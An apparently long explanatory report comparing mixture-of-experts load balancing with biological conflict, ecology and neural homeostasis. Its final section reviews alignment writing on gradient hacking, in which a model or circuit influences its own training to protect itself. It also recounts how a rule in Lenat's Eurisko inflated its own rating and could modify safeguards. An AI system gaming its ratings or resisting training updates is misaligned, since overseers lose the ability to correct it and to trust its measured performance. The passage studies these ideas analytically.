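where $c$ is the cost of policing, $d$ the cost of cooperating, $r$ the relatedness within the group and $K$ the weight of the second period. In a group of four unrelated members with $d = 0.5$, the cost must be below $0.5K$. Policing therefore can't spread if the later benefits count for little. Balancing likewise accepts some worse assignments early in training in exchange for more useful experts later. That trade clearly paid off in Shazeer and colleagues' language model.

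Top-k selection also strengthens the comparison with biological conflict, because an expert can keep tokens that an unselected expert would handle better. But this is lock-in rather than cheating, since ordinary training doesn't favour changes for their ability to win tokens.

Ostracism removes selfish members from a group, and policing keeps members from gaining by selfishness. Balancing instead keeps the leading expert, which still trains on the same loss, and gives the other experts more training. The analogy with biological conflict therefore describes the harm from collapse reasonably well, but it doesn't explain well how balancing repairs that harm.

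### Rare types and coexisting species

Rare-type advantage, or negative frequency-dependent selection, is a better model for the load-balancing loss. A type does well when rare and loses its advantage as it becomes common. The classic example is the sex ratio, which Ronald Fisher explained in 1930. Suppose 20 males and 80 females have 160 offspring. Males average eight offspring each and females two, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and the shortage of males shrinks.

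This report proposes the comparison with experts, but the mathematics is similar. The loss gives each expert a penalty equal to its load, so an expert becomes less attractive as it gains tokens. Mouzouni's congestion game makes the same assumption by subtracting a crowding penalty from each expert's quality. Neither case requires one member to police another.

Kiselev's two-expert model suggests that a router may not need to give rarely used experts an outright advantage. Balancing only has to weaken the leading expert's reinforcement until decay can cancel what remains. A heavily used expert could then still gain somewhat from being heavily used without taking over. The biological comparison is inexact mainly because rare types in nature increase by leaving more offspring, while an underused expert only gets more tokens.

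Ecologists such as Peter Chesson explain that species can coexist stably when each limits its own growth more than its rivals' growth, for example because they eat different foods. A model's experts could coexist similarly if each were best at a different kind of token. Falke and colleagues' multilingual models fit this idea, since some loss of balance let experts concentrate on particular languages.

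*E = T*H/(O+B)*, by Zhang Qingjun, makes the ecological comparison explicitly. Zhang trained an image classifier with 16 experts in four groups from three random starting points. Accuracy was about 47.5% each time, although the groups divided the work differently:

| Run | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 18% | 9% | 28% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 21% | 46% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 13% | 20% |

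One group's share of the work fell to 0.9% after 30 passes through the data and recovered to 9.1% by the end. In a separate comparison, doubling the experts from 16 to 32 raised the number of dead experts from 7 to 25 after 40 passes, so adding experts did not by itself create more distinct roles.

These are useful illustrations but weak evidence for an ecological theory. The paper claims that its formula can guarantee that experts survive without a balancing loss, yet it credits that loss with reviving dead experts. Its language models had perplexities from about 6,900 to 37,800, so they had learned very little. Ecology helps explain why several divisions of labour can be equally good and why some experts survive without balancing, but it does little to explain how a balancing rule works.

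### Neurons that adjust their own thresholds

Homeostasis in the brain keeps neurons from firing far too much or hardly at all. *From asynchronous states to Griffiths phases and back* (2023), a study of simulated neural circuits, lists several mechanisms, including changes in firing thresholds and connection strengths. Some involve neighbouring neurons. For example, certain inhibitory neurons strengthen their connections to neurons that fire too much.

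*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) applies the idea to artificial neurons. Its rule, which doesn't use gradient descent, raises a neuron's threshold when the neuron fires too often. This is meant to keep a layer from ending up with a few constantly active neurons and many silent ones, an imbalance that sounds much like routing collapse.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, use a rule that is almost identical to a routing bias. Each neuron has an offset $\beta$ that changes after every batch according to its average firing rate $\rho$, the fraction of inputs for which it is active:

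$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta + 0.001 & \text{if } \rho \text{ is below the target range} \\ \beta - 0.001 & \text{if } \rho \text{ is above it} \end{cases}$$

In one study of image classifiers trained on long sequences of tasks, most neurons stopped firing under ordinary training, and the networks became worse at learning new tasks. On one series of tasks, keeping every neuron active for about half of its inputs raised accuracy by 0.99 percentage points over an otherwise identical network. The comparison network already had other protections against inactive neurons, which may be why the gain was modest.

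Neurons' firing rates don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one neuron can fire more often without making another fire less. Robine and colleagues' rule therefore helps even where units don't compete for a limited resource, because it keeps them in a range where they can learn. This supports the practical explanation of balancing over the one based on conflict.

Feedback of this kind also differs from rare-type advantage in its effect. A crowding penalty reduces an imbalance, while a bias keeps adjusting until the imbalance is gone or other changes interfere. In Mouzouni's game, an expert with a quality advantage of 1 still receives 54% of the tokens when the crowding penalty is 10. If biases that move by 0.001 per batch replace the penalty, the gap between the biases grows while the loads are uneven, and after 500 batches it cancels the advantage and gives a 50–50 split.

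Real neurons don't all have the same target firing rate. *Cortical Circuits from Scratch* (2017) models a piece of cortex in which each neuron's threshold changes with the logarithm of its firing rate divided by its own target. For a neuron with a target of 10 firings per second, rates of 100 and 1 produce equal and opposite corrections. Firing rates in the cortex probably follow a lognormal distribution, in which most neurons fire slowly and a few fire much more often.

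Standard balancing rules instead give all experts the same target. Robine and colleagues found that a uniform target can reduce accuracy even in networks of artificial neurons. In their most accurate network for the task sequence, firing rates varied widely between neurons, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy by 0.53 points. In a network with a different kind of normalisation, the same target raised accuracy by 0.19 points. If experts are like neurons in this respect, some should perhaps have permanently higher loads than others, although hardware would limit how uneven the loads could be.

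Homeostasis is the rival comparison that explains the most about balancing. It matches the rule behind routing biases almost exactly and gives a reason for restraining busy units that doesn't depend on conflict. Rare-type advantage explains the load-balancing loss better, and coexistence better explains the division of labour that remains.

### Evasion or a poorly chosen measure

Even when loads are balanced, experts can do almost the same work, and a few can hold most of the routing mass. Both problems resemble evasion of policing in biology. They count as evasion only if some expert gains by escaping the balancing rule and training favours the escape because of that gain.

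Similar experts fail this test, because an expert gains no extra tokens or training by resembling its neighbours. A simpler explanation is that the rule doesn't measure similarity. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) notes that balancing limits how much each expert is used, not what it learns. In their work on gradient agreement, Li and colleagues also tested a method that moves examples away from experts whose other examples have conflicting gradients. It produced the most even loads, with a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.031, but its accuracy was 74.4%, against 75.9% for training on the task alone.

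The balancing rule may also cause some of the similarity between experts. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) measured how redundant the experts became during training with a standard load-balancing loss. Most of the redundancy appeared early, when routing was least stable. The paper attributes this to unstable routing sending similar tokens to many different experts. An alternative loss that keeps similar tokens together almost stopped the increase. If that explanation is right, the redundancy is a side effect of the balancing rule rather than a result of experts evading it.

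Uneven routing mass is a more plausible case of evasion, because an expert with larger routing weights gets a stronger training signal, and Wang and colleagues' biases don't change those weights. An overused expert can lose tokens near the cutoff but keep high weights on the rest.

But an expert can also have a high weight because its output improves the combined output. Shazeer and colleagues' results also provide some evidence against evasion. Penalising uneven routing mass alone reduced the coefficient of variation of the loads to 0.17, from 3.01 without any penalty, so the two measures moved together, though imperfectly. If experts had evaded the penalty by shifting the imbalance from routing mass to load, the loads should have stayed very uneven or become more so.

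A stronger test would be to tighten the rule on loads partway through training and track routing mass. If evasion is occurring, a few experts' weights should rise in response, and lowering them again should improve the model's predictions. If the higher weights are justified, lowering them should make the predictions worse. The informal notes by Li, Jin and colleagues, which reported uneven routing mass in late layers, don't include such a test.

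*Load Balancing Neurons* describes something closer to an arms race. The network's ordinary learned biases can push against the controller's offsets, and Robine and colleagues saw the learned biases grow. They recommend a normalisation layer before the offset to limit this. The opposition resembles a gene evolving around its suppressor, but it doesn't come from a selfish part. Gradient descent adjusts the learned biases to reduce the whole network's error, while the controller adjusts its offsets to reach a target firing rate. If either departs from what benefits the whole network, it is the controller. Jin and colleagues report large overrides in Kimi K3, where biases often outweigh the router's first choice. These could come from a similar opposition, but nobody has shown this.

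So "a poorly chosen measure" describes most of these cases better. The standard loss is imperfect even as a measure of balance, because balanced routing doesn't minimise it, as *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also notes. The Standing Committees in trained models may be another example, since they can't be detected from average loads over varied text.

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) uses a broader measure, the mutual information between tokens and experts. This is the entropy of the average routing probabilities minus the average entropy of each token's routing probabilities, so it is highest when experts are used equally overall and each token's probability is concentrated on one expert. The earlier router, which gave 97% to one of four experts and a different one for each quarter of the tokens, scores 0.88 of the maximum. A router that gave every expert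 25% on every token would score 0.

This score distinguishes decisive routing from random routing, which load alone can't do. It doesn't show whether the experts differ, because four identical experts with decisive routing would also score 0.88. Testing that requires swapping or removing experts and checking how the predictions change.

### What writers on AI alignment take from genetic conflict

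Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use genetic conflict to think about gradient hacking. This is the possibility that a model, or part of one, influences its own training to protect or favour itself. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares gradient hacking with meiotic drive in her post *Genes did misalignment first* (2025). She wrote most of the post in 2022 and labels this comparison speculative.

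Elmore distinguishes two kinds of gradient hacking, one by a model with its own goals and the other by a circuit that merely resists change. She compares the first to cancer, whose cells evade the body's controls, and the second to a driving gene. The circuit needs no plan to persist, because the training signal might not reach it or any change to it might increase the loss.

Sparse layers clearly satisfy the first of these conditions, although applying her argument to them is this report's own proposal. An expert that isn't selected for a token gets no gradient from the task, so training can't rewrite it, but it also has no effect on the output for that token. A dominant expert has plenty of influence but also receives the most training. Neither has both the influence and the protection from change that a successful gradient hacker would need.

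Her other condition is more relevant to dominant experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues caused damage by blocking a single heavily used expert, which suggests that a large change to such an expert could raise the loss. That could make an expert hard to displace, but it doesn't mean the expert has acquired a way to resist updates.

A part of an AI system can gain credit it hasn't earned. In 1983, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described this happening in Eurisko, a program that invented rules and rated their usefulness. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Rules could modify any safeguard in the code, so Lenat finally set aside a small part of the program that they couldn't change.

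Eurisko's rules could edit a record that its ratings depended on. In a standard layer, the router computes each expert's score, and the expert can't edit the load counter or its own routing bias. Experts that score themselves, as in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, are closer to Eurisko, because a change inside the expert can raise its score without improving its output. Tests so far haven't found runaway signals, but one would expect a conflict between parts to appear first in experts of this kind.

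Elmore considers recombination the most important genetic means of alignment. Recombination shuffles genes between paired chromosomes, so a gene may have different partners in the next generation. Over time, this favors genes that work well with many different partners. Elmore sees no direct counterpart in gradient descent. In discussion of the post, she said this was because recombination requires matching copies of each chromosome, both in an organism and across a population, and a network's parameters have nothing like that.

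Readers of the post suggested dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Dropout stops neurons from relying on fixed partners, so it shares one effect of recombination. But every neuron returns to the same place afterwards, and no new combination passes to a next generation.

Top-k routing also varies an expert's partners from token to token, though the router doesn't pick them at random. It never separates an expert from its router direction, and the two learn from the same tokens throughout training, a little like genes that an inversion keeps together. Shuffling router directions among experts would break that link, but it would send most tokens to experts that had never learned to handle them. Genes can survive reshuffling because the copy that replaces one usually does nearly the same job. Experts would have to be nearly interchangeable to survive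 it, which would defeat much of the purpose of having many of them.
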